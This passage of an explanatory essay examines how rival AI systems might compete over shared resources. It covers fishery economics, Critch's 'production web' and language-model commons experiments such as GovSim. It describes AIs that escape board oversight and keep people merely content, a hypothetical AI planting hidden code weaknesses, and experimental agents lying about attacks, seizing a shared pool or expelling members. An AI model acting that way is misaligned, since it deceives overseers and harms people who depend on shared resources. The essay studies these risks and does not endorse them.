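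Armies have no such authority above them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that they should still copy the idea by building automatic pauses into military AI. An army could do this alone where a pause would do it little harm, for example by requiring approval before its drones cross a border. Where a pause would expose it to attack, it would need its enemy to pause too, and a way to check that the enemy had. Rival AIs would face the same problem with each other, and people caught between them could not impose a pause unless they still controlled the power supply or the chips.

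### When reviewers can't keep up

People have begun to drop out of some decisions even without a rival that acts every second. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose from about 21 changes a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

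The number of changes tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. About half of all changes continued to get a person's approval with no comment.

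Reviewing less seems to have done the company little harm. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to completion. By the rule above, the company had good reason to review less. These results count against the assumption that less human review must lead to more mistakes.

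However, He and colleagues point out that these measures leave out undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, so the results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a slow one. If an AI deliberately planted a weakness, the number of reversals would stay the same until somebody found it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit how much its developers could spend on it, so other firms may not have changed as quickly.

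The stakes are far higher when an army uses AI to choose targets. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre says armies are gradually automating how they find targets and present them to the people who decide. A longer list of targets is enough to make human review harder, even if no rival has sped up.

If an army's AI proposes 100 targets a day and ten officers check them in 12-hour shifts, each officer has ten targets and over an hour for each. If a better AI proposes 10,000 targets a day, the same officers have about 43 seconds for each. An officer might well notice in an hour that a supposed barracks is really a clinic, but would probably miss it in 43 seconds.

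The officers would still make the final decision on every target, but their check would be much weaker, because a person is unlikely to catch an error if they have little time or see only what the AI has selected. The software company's reviewers also made the final decision on the changes they approved without comment.

### Would it help to remove one competitor?

Andrew Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that a government may achieve very little by shutting down a single reckless company that is pushing people out of decisions. The company may be part of a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people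 can lead at different times, and the group still arrives.

The production web is Critch's main example of how such a process could remove people from power. In this scenario, software firms start selling AI tools that manage staff and recommend business decisions. Managers find the tools can do nearly all their work. Companies that automate make deals faster, and the rest fall behind unless they automate too. Soon the automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade mostly with each other. Because banks run by people are too slow for them, these companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

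Company boards can no longer tell whether the AIs are serving people or only keeping people content. The courts offer little help, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

In Critch's second version, the AI tools replace engineers before managers. In the third, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. All three versions end the same way, because competition keeps rewarding whoever is faster. If a government closed the most automated of ten firms, the other nine would still be competing, and one of them would take over its customers. Selfish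 strategies can spread even without bankruptcies, because others imitate them.

One objection is that competition alone does not explain why people lose. A company whose AI served its owners would also automate, trade at high speed and grow as quickly as it could, and would then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. Competition may determine how much a firm has to produce and reinvest, but not who benefits in the end, and a rich machine economy could keep humans alive and well with a small share of its output. If food or oxygen began to run short, an AI that served its owners would warn them and try to secure a supply. On this view, the production web ends badly because its AIs are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy is to align each of them properly.

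Critch replies that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first holds regular meetings with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this because other boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch accepts that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He thinks the danger comes earlier, when companies that care only about growth can outcompete the rest.

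He also warns against treating "almost aligned" as "aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This comparison is persuasive only if small departures from the owners' wishes build up uncorrected. Regular meetings can correct them, so it matters a great deal that competition makes holding meetings a disadvantage.

Critch shows why boards might stop checking their AIs. According to the objection, they could do so fairly safely if the AIs were aligned well enough to need no correction. Misaligned AIs don't meet that condition. Aligning one company's AI would protect people only if that company could keep up with competitors whose AIs act without asking for approval. Otherwise the boards would have to agree to slow down together, and somebody would have to be able to enforce the agreement on all of them, as the SEC could with the stock exchanges.

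## Why would rival AIs ruin resources they all need?

Critch's company boards would all prefer to slow down, but none gains by slowing down alone. Fishing fleets have the same problem, and economists worked out much of the theory by studying them. A fishery is a *commons*, a shared resource that anyone can draw on and that heavy use depletes. If rival AIs shared such a resource, each could act sensibly given its own goals, and together they could still ruin it.

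### Boats and cattle

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traces most overfishing to the fact that fish in the sea earn nobody any rent, meaning the value of a resource beyond the cost of harvesting it. Suppose a boat costs $10,000 a season to run. With 10 boats at sea, each catches fish worth $20,000, and every extra boat lowers the value of each boat's catch by $1,000. Someone who owned the whole fishery would send 10 boats and make a profit of $100,000. Without an owner, new boats keep joining until there are 20, which together catch no more fish than the 10 did and make no profit.

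The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in 1968 with a pasture open to all, where every herder keeps adding cattle until the grass is ruined. Karpoff (2021) argues in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* that Hardin got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed individual freedom and a growing population on a limited planet, whereas Gordon blamed the fact that nobody had the right to keep others out. If Hardin were right, a handful of AIs might be too few to do much harm. Karpoff points out that on Gordon's account, two rivals are enough to waste part of a resource's value.

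One careful user cannot save the resource either. Karpoff quotes two American fisheries biologists who warned in 1919 that whatever a fish canner in Alaska spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models how much rivals would take if all of them understood this and planned ahead. In the model, two countries fish the same waters. If a stock of size s remains after a year's fishing, it regrows to s^α by the next year, where α is between 0 and 1, and an unfished stock settles at a size of 1. Each country values a catch c at log c, so a 1% bigger catch is worth the same to it whether the catch is large or small. It values a benefit next year at β times the same benefit this year.

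A single owner has to decide how much to leave. If it leaves 1% more fish, next year's stock is about α% larger, and so is next year's catch if the owner takes its usual share. The year after, the catch is α²% larger, and so on. With each year discounted by β, the total gain is

αβ + (αβ)² + (αβ)³ + … = αβ / (1 − αβ)

times the value of a 1% bigger catch today. If αβ is 0.9, this comes to 9. The owner therefore does best when the fish it leaves are nine times the fish it takes, because at that point moving one more fish from one pile to the other gains nothing. It takes 10% and leaves 90%, which is αβ.

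Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out the two-country case in full, and *Fish Wars* extends the game to any number of countries. Each rival makes the same calculation as the owner, since its own future catches also rise and fall with the stock. But it wants the remaining fish to be nine times its *own* catch. With two rivals, the stock divides into 11 parts, one for each country and nine left in the sea, so about 82% remains. With five, it divides into 14 parts, and 64% remains. In general, n rivals leave a fraction

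αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ)

A fish left in the sea benefits all five countries, but each country counts only the benefit to itself. If each counted the benefit to all five, they would leave 90% of the fish, as the owner does.

The table shows the long-run results of these choices for α = 10/11 and β = 0.99, so αβ = 0.9. The last two columns are percentages of the unfished stock.

| Countries | Each takes per year | Left to regrow | Long-run stock | Long-run yearly catch, all countries |
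|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 82% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 7% | 64% | 1% | 0.4% |

Each of the five takes a smaller share than the single owner would, so none of them looks greedy. But in the long run the five together catch about an eighth as much as the owner would.

The stock never dies out in this model, because a small stock regrows very quickly. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a fixed percentage. If it grows 15% a year and β is 0.9, a single owner leaves enough for the stock to grow by 3.5% a year, while two rivals leave so little that it shrinks by about 6% a year towards zero.

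### Would patient AIs do better?

An AI might care about the distant future far more than a fishing company does, but in the fish war, patience alone hardly helps to conserve the stock. If the five countries in the table valued the future as much as the present, they would leave 67% of the stock instead of 64%. Each country would still ignore the harm its catch did to the others.

Patience helps much more if rivals can punish each other. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let the countries remember what the others had done. They can then agree to fish lightly, and to return to the fish war permanently if anyone cheats. With the table's regrowth rate, this threat can keep two countries fishing like a single owner as long as each values next year's benefits at least slightly more than half as much as this year's.

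That requirement is low, but AIs in a fast contest might not meet it. An AI that sees a 50% chance of being destroyed before the next round should value that round's benefits at about half, however patient it is. The threat of future punishment then no longer deters it. Rivals also have to notice cheating before they can punish it. Patience among AIs is therefore a better reason for hope once a contest has settled down than while each AI still fears being eliminated.

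Another solution is for every country to fix its whole schedule of catches in advance. Amir and Nannerup found that the rivals would then leave as many fish as a single owner would. The damage occurs because countries can adjust their catches, so when one spares fish, the others take more. AIs might fix such schedules if they could make enforceable deals, but the result holds only when there is little uncertainty about how the resource will grow.

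### What Ostrom found

People often manage commons better than the fish war suggests. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many users of forests, fisheries and irrigation systems around the world had drawn up their own rules and kept the resource productive for a long time. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* lists eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the conditions against 91 later studies. The studies averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Among the 77 individual cases examined, every condition had at least twice as many cases in its favour as against it. This is good evidence that the conditions correlate with success, but weaker evidence that they cause it, since a community that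 already gets on well may find it easier to keep good rules.

| Ostrom's condition | Could it hold among rival AIs? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and where it ends | Yes for a power grid, but an AI that can copy itself could keep adding users |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Probably, since AIs could work out such rules quickly |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes, if there are only a few AIs |
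| Users, or people answerable to them, monitor the resource and its use | Easier for power stations than for what runs inside a data centre |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences | Only if a first offence doesn't decide the contest |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | AIs could talk within seconds, but would need a judge they all trusted |
| The government recognises the users' right to make rules | AIs might not need permission, but would have no government to back them up |
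| Small arrangements nested within larger ones for large resources | Possibly, for example with separate rules for each regional grid |

The condition on penalties seems the hardest to meet. A herder who grazes one cow too many gains only a little milk, so the neighbours can start with a warning. An AI that breaks an agreement by seizing a chip factory might become strong enough to ignore every later penalty. Ostrom also found that the pessimistic theory predicts behaviour fairly well when users don't know one another and can't communicate effectively. AIs could communicate, but they might have little reason to believe each other. Experiments such as GovSim test how much communication helps language-model agents share a simulated resource.

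Another remedy is to turn the commons into property. Karpoff credits the economist Harold Demsetz with the insight that property rights tend to develop once the losses from sharing exceed the cost of defining and enforcing them. Rival AIs would therefore have more reason to divide up a resource as it became scarcer. If each AI could defend its own region, it would look after the power stations there as a single owner would. But the air and orbits are hard to fence off, and defending a border also uses up resources.

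Both remedies work by excluding outsiders. Ostrom's first condition separates legitimate users from everyone else, and property gives its owner the right to exclude. If the AIs drew the boundaries, they might manage the shared resources well but shut people out of them.

### Paying to arrive first

When a resource goes to whoever reaches it first, rivals can waste much of its value racing for it. Suppose two AIs want the same power station. Each uses computing power and equipment to get there faster, and the loser gets nothing in return. In the simplest models of such races, the two together use up resources worth, on average, about as much as the prize.

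In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out where this leads if it continues long enough. He imagines colonists who spread between stars by launching "seeds", small craft that can start a new colony. The first seed to land on an unclaimed site owns it, because nobody can enforce a claim against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Imagine a colony that launches 1,000 seeds, of which two survive to found new colonies. Its lineage would double at the frontier with each generation. A rival could trade that growth for speed by launching fewer seeds earlier, or by sending them farther and losing more on the way. Its descendants would pull ahead and claim the next sites first. This trade remains worthwhile until, on average, only one seed per colony survives. Colonies at the frontier grow enormously but use all of that growth to keep their place.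 Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson's conclusion requires many generations, so that the fastest colonists have time to crowd out the rest. *Space races* notes that if seeds could travel very long distances in one trip, there would be few generations and competition might favour other strategies. A fast contest on Earth would also have few generations, but superhuman AIs could foresee the advantage of arriving first, so they wouldn't need generations of selection to start racing. In Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate.

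Space might also offer the AIs a way out of the contest, since it holds far more resources than Earth. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us. Less than a billionth of its light reaches Earth. An AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving our planet alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that AIs would still give up something, however small, by letting Earth keep its sunlight. He compares this to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 out of $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily do. Yudkowsky's argument shows that abundance alone is not a reason to spare anything, though an AI that cared even slightly about people could spare them while giving up very little.

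The abundance of resources in space would also come too late to ease a competition that lasts weeks or months, because an AI would first need rockets, factories and electricity on Earth. Since whichever AI left first could claim the most, that abundance might make the struggle over launch sites worse.

### From fish to power stations

The theory fits some of the resources AIs would want better than others. Orbits are close to a commons. If one AI destroys a rival's satellite, the fragments can hit the attacker's own satellites and create more fragments. The attacker would bear only part of the damage. Drag from the thin upper air clears debris from low orbits within years, but higher orbits can take centuries to clear.

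Using electricity today doesn't leave less for tomorrow, but rival AIs can ruin the grid that carries it. If together they draw more power than the stations supply, safety equipment starts to disconnect customers and generators, and the whole region may lose power. An AI that cut its demand to prevent this would just leave more power for the others to use.

Chips are different because an AI that controls a data centre can keep others out of it. The fish war applies here to investment. An AI can use its chips and factories to fight now or to build more factories for later. If its rivals can seize what it builds, new factories are like fish left in the sea for others to catch, and every AI will build too few. An AI that holds land can also easily keep others out, so most of the waste would come from the race to claim sites with good power lines and water.

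Data centres also need somewhere to release their heat. If several used the same river for cooling, each would return warmer water, and those downstream would have more trouble cooling their chips. The AIs would have reason to agree on a limit to how much they heat the river, but they would set it to protect the chips.

### What only people need

A limit that protects chips might not protect people. A processor can work at 70°C, while a few hours in very humid air at 35°C can kill a healthy person. Suppose the AIs built reactors that released as much heat as 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, about sixty times humanity's present energy use. The heat alone would eventually warm the planet by roughly one or two degrees. The AIs would need a little more cooling, but farmers in hot countries could lose their harvests.

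AIs might have no reason to set a limit on other resources. Machines don't need the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that run out in Critch's scenarios. An AI that wants a wheat field as a site for solar panels has no reason to preserve the soil.

Suppose five AIs cooperated fully and so solved the fish war. They would keep the grid running, the orbits clear and the factories repaired, as a single careful owner would. But a single owner that placed no value on next year's wheat would not preserve the soil to grow it. Cooperation protects only what at least one of the AIs wants to keep. It would spare people the blackouts caused by a fight over the grid, but it would not save the farmland unless one of the AIs cared about it.

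AIs that depended on human engineers would indirectly need food, water and breathable air, but only until robots could do the engineers' work.

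## What happens when language-model agents share a limited resource?

Economic theory predicts that rivals will overuse a shared resource, but Ostrom found many communities that had learned not to. Since 2024, researchers have tested how AI systems behave in this position by having language models play fishing crews, electricity producers and armed factory owners. In these experiments, an *agent* is a language model that reads a description of its situation, replies with an action, and then reads the result. Agents often ruin the resource, but how often depends on whether they can talk to each other, how scarce the resource is, how many agents share it, and how researchers word the task.

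### The GovSim lake

The best-known of these experiments is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents can talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to that limit, but if the stock drops below five tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months.

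The five agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, they leave 40, which double to 80. Taking 12 tons each again leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, which empties it.

One greedy agent can also do a lot of damage. If four agents take 10 tons of fish each and the fifth takes 30, the lake holds only 60 tons the next month. It would then refill in a single month only if all five agents together caught no more than 10 tons.

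Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two versions with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the other models never did, and the smallest ones used up the resource in the first month.

The researchers then let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months before adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%. In one run that ended well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the other agents talked to it. The others had no way to punish it, so persuasion can sometimes work on an agent with selfish instructions.

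### Talk and a reminder

Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. In most conversations, they agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group to talk to, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Nothing forced the agents to keep their promises, but they could all see the catches afterwards, and all but the newcomer had the same instructions. Rival AIs with conflicting goals would have more reason to break an agreement and better ways to hide that they had broken it.

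The researchers got a larger improvement by adding a single sentence, which reminded each agent that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, there would be less next month. This lengthened the average run by four months. They call the idea "universalization", after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to work out, so some of the improvement may have come from help with arithmetic.

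Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version, running each setup three times. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run, while the smaller models from the original study again failed within two months. With the reminder, the small model GPT-4o-mini survived for twelve months instead of one. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, survived the whole year without it.

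They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini in the same group, without the reminder.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs that lasted the year | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | All | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | A third | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | None | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | None | 1.3 |

GPT-4o-mini usually took too much in the first month and cut back once the DeepSeek agents had explained the problem. With three or more careless agents, the resource was usually gone by the time the conversation started. A group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent also failed, after about four months on average, so a careful majority does not guarantee survival. In a fast contest between AIs, early actions might likewise matter more than any later agreement.

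### Draining a reserve they could have kept

When agents run out of a resource, they may have had too little to begin with. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by calculating what the agents could have achieved. Four copies of one model played small electricity producers with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They could draw on a shared reserve, add to it, or switch off some of their own demand. The agents were told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. They could not talk to each other.

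The study covered 180 runs of 24 rounds with three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. After using their own supplies, the four agents together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round. As long as the reserve could replace that much, agents using any of the three models kept it at or very near half full. When it could replace at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to get electricity from the public grid, over 90% of it in the second half of the run, so they had mostly harmed their own future supply.

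This was avoidable despite the shortage. The researchers calculated that a planner with the same options could have kept the reserve half full by giving up some consumption. Even four purely selfish agents could have preserved it if each valued each round 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, they would have drained it about as badly as the language models did.

Patience hardly helped in the fish war, but a little more of it would have been enough here, probably because these agents gain nothing by drawing more electricity than they need, while a fishing country always wants a bigger catch. The comparison does not show that the models are actually impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning or a weak understanding of how the reserve renews itself would produce the same behavior.

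### Why large groups do worse

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups with a method that needs little computation. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Half of the requests asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the individual player. The 9,216 resulting programs could then play each other without calling a language model at every move.

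One of their three games is the public goods game. Each player has a coin and can keep it or put it in a common pot. The pot doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. If all players contribute, each ends up with two coins. But in a group of four, a player who contributes gets back only half of its own coin, and in a group of 64 it gets back about 3%. The larger the group, the more a player gains by keeping its coin.

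In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a stock that regrows. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be selfish or cooperative. Users tended to copy others who had earned more. The table shows how well the population did after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

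| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives in small groups because some happen to contain only cooperators, who earn so much that others copy them. If half of all users cooperate, one in 16 groups of four contains only cooperators, but almost no groups of 64 do.

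Groups could also do badly without selfish instructions. The researchers tested groups of up to 256, each made up of strategies from a single model. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies for the shared stock reached only half the best possible result, even when all of them were meant to serve the group.

These results are a warning about markets in which people pick whichever AI earns the most, as managers do in Critch's production web. They apply less to a few powerful AIs that can recognise and talk to each other, because the players in these games were anonymous and did not communicate. A contest among only three to ten blocs, as Kokotajlo imagined, would be closer to the small groups in these games. Giving copies of a model different values might leave more room for humans among many factions, but these results suggest it would also make shared resources harder to protect.

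### Crowding without greed

Agents can also waste a resource because they all have the same idea. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent had one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. One server could handle six jobs a round, and the other could handle two. In one test, nine agents learned with one round left that the larger server, which had been down, was working again.

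All nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server in each of 24 trials. Each time, six jobs finished, three failed, and the smaller server went unused. Any one agent that switched to the smaller server would certainly have finished its job. The other four models tested, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also left capacity unused. But when the researchers gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out across the servers and completed more jobs.

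Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether a mix of AIs from different developers wastes less of a shared resource depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource that could serve only some of them. A mix of models that learned from experience rarely overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about half of the agents, but when it could serve fewer, the mix caused more overloads than identical agents that decided by flipping a coin.

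The coin was weighted to match the available capacity, which made it hard to outperform, and the models were very small by today's standards. Johnson's result is still evidence against relying on variety, especially since AIs would have most reason to fight over scarce resources.

### An agent that can take everything

In most of these games, the agents have equal power, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares equal and unequal versions of the same game. Four agents share a pool of $120 for at most twelve rounds. After each round, whatever they leave in the pool doubles, up to the original $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. In the equal version, no agent can take more than $30 a round. In another version, one agent is a "king" that moves last and can take everything the other three leave in the pool.

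Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns $5 from its own share and $15 from the $60 that remains, and the pool is full again next round. If it takes the whole $75, it earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. Even a completely selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round. Its position is much like that of a fishery's sole owner, who can expect to benefit from the fish they leave.

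Most of the kings took too much anyway. Across eleven models, the survival rate was 73% lower with a king than among equals, and 87% lower if the king could also lie about the size of the pool. With a "boss" that moved last but had to respect the usual limit, the survival rate was 35% lower, so the right to take everything accounted for just over half of the drop under a king. Borah's game follows an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which giving one person a king's powers also undermined cooperation among humans.

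An AI with much better weapons than its rivals might resemble a king, but it could not count on keeping its position. If it expected to lose that position soon, it would have good reason to take everything now. However, its rivals might be able to resist or hide part of the pool, which the king's subjects cannot do.

### Laws, leaders and punishment

GovSim agents could make agreements but could not enforce them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, fine an agent, share out savings or expel a member, and the software enforced any law that a majority voted for. The game was also harsher, because each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it could not get them.

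Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models. When the lake could feed everyone, 75% of groups with laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. The difference may be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, 2.5% of groups with laws and none without laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

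The agents understood that removing someone could save the group. They often proposed it, but only 1.6% of bills that named the agent to be expelled passed. Rehm then varied how the ballot presented one expulsion law. The law won 8% of votes when a preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. In the second case, two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them knew what the law did.

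People caught in a contest between AIs might be worse off than these agents. The people would probably have no vote, and a rule about land or electricity might harm them later, as a side effect the rule doesn't mention. The agents were much more willing to accept that kind of harm.

A shared reserve made expulsion largely unnecessary. When the group started with 100 units in a common treasury, it avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs on the shrinking lake and kept all five members in nearly all of those runs.

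Leaders can help if they cannot take whatever they want. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected a leader who guided their discussions, but each agent still set its own catch. Groups with elected leaders did better than groups with appointed leaders or none. The agents most often elected candidates who cared about the group's total reward, but there might be no such candidate among rival misaligned AIs.

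Punishment works only if someone is willing to give something up to carry it out. Borah describes a 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could punish others who didn't contribute. Models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to avoid the sacrifice that punishing required and contributed less themselves, which left both them and the group worse off.

### Adding weapons

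*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* by Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) describes the experiment closest to an armed contest. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each control factories and weapons, and each can attack a neighbour and steal its factories. Polluting factories use up a shared biosphere, and so do an agent's weapons if it has more of them than clean factories, but only the excess weapons count. If the biosphere runs out, all the agents lose. The researchers misled the agents into believing that they could restore it.

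When agents could announce whom they planned to attack next, the shared biosphere they depended on ran out in 7% of runs instead of 40%. But the number of attacks rose slightly, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

Agents did something other than what they had announced 44% of the time, and 65% of the time when the instructions allowed them to lie. Most of these mismatches were empty threats or attacks on a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but some agents may have changed their plans when the situation changed, so the true rate of deception is probably lower.

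Showing agents how truthful their neighbours had been hardly changed how often they lied, but it kept the biosphere from ever running out. Without this record, the biosphere ran out in 13% of runs. When the biosphere was plentiful, agents that could see how much was left preserved less of it (57%) than agents that could not (73%). The paper's abstract describes the opposite effect, and this comparison rests on only five runs of each kind.

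### Do stronger models do better?

In GovSim, the models that were best at predicting what others would catch survived longest. Newer models have less trouble when all agents are equal. GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 kept the shared pool from running out in every run of the equal-agents version of Borah's game, without communicating. GPT-4o-mini did too, although it had emptied the GovSim lake in the first month, so Borah's game is probably easier.

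In runs with a king, GPT-5's pool collapsed every time, after about four rounds on average, while the older GPT-4o's always survived. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a written test, but as king it took about 96% of whatever the others had left.

More time to reason also had mixed effects. In the electricity game, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve stayed below half full on average. With more reasoning, Gemini reduced this gap from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did not improve. On Rehm's shrinking lake, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. In every successful run, the agents had reduced the size of the group, and they got better at saving the resource partly because they were more willing to remove those who depended on it.

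Most of the 2026 studies used small, cheap models, so they may understate what the best current systems can do. More capable models should avoid failures that come from bad arithmetic or poor foresight, but they would still have an incentive to take what a rival would otherwise take. That incentive leads the countries in the fish war to overfish even though they understand their situation perfectly.

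### From simulated lakes to real rivals

Researchers give these agents their goals through instructions, whereas a misaligned AI would have acquired its goals in training. The difference matters because the agents are very sensitive to instructions. In another of Rehm's tests, 91% of agents on the shrinking lake voted for their own removal after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading a sentence about self-interest. An AI with firm goals of its own would probably be harder to sway.

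The story used to present the game also affects how models behave. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishing game into one about housemates who have to take out the trash, but kept the arithmetic the same. Nearly all the models succeeded, including several that had emptied the lake within two months in the fishing version. If changing the story makes that much difference, results from the fishing game are not a good guide to how AIs would treat a power grid.

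The agents also have nothing at stake outside the game, even if they run out of fish. Their training data probably included many accounts of overfishing and its lessons, so they may partly be repeating what they have read about how fishing crews should behave. An AI that was really at risk of being shut down might be far less generous.

Many of the groups consist of copies of one model. Copies may agree more easily, but they may also crowd onto the same server. More importantly, every agent on the GovSim lake has a use for next year's fish, whereas rival AIs might disagree about whether a resource is worth keeping. In most of these games, agents also can't use their catch to destroy each other.

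No people depend on the shared resources in these experiments, but outside the laboratory people already depend on resources that automated programs use. Willis and colleagues mention programs that were competing to download training data for language models and accidentally knocked some small code-hosting websites offline, harming the people who used them. A modest change to GovSim could test for the same kind of harm, by adding villagers who drink from the lake but cannot fish, vote or join the conversation. The agents might leave these villagers without clean water even if they managed the fish perfectly.

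## What does the Scramble for Africa show?

Africans in the late nineteenth century were in a position like that of the villagers who cannot join the conversation. European powers divided the continent among themselves in the Scramble for Africa. In 1870 they held about a tenth of it, mostly near the coasts. By 1914, according to the Hoover Institution, seven of them had partitioned nearly 90% of it. The historian Thomas Pakenham counts 30 new colonies and protectorates, with 110 million people. Only Ethiopia and Liberia stayed independent.

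No single power ended up ruling Africa. Britain and France took the largest shares, and Germany, Belgium, Portugal, Italy and Spain took the rest. The seven powers were still rivals when the partition was complete, but Africans had lost control of their countries anyway.

### Claims to keep a rival out

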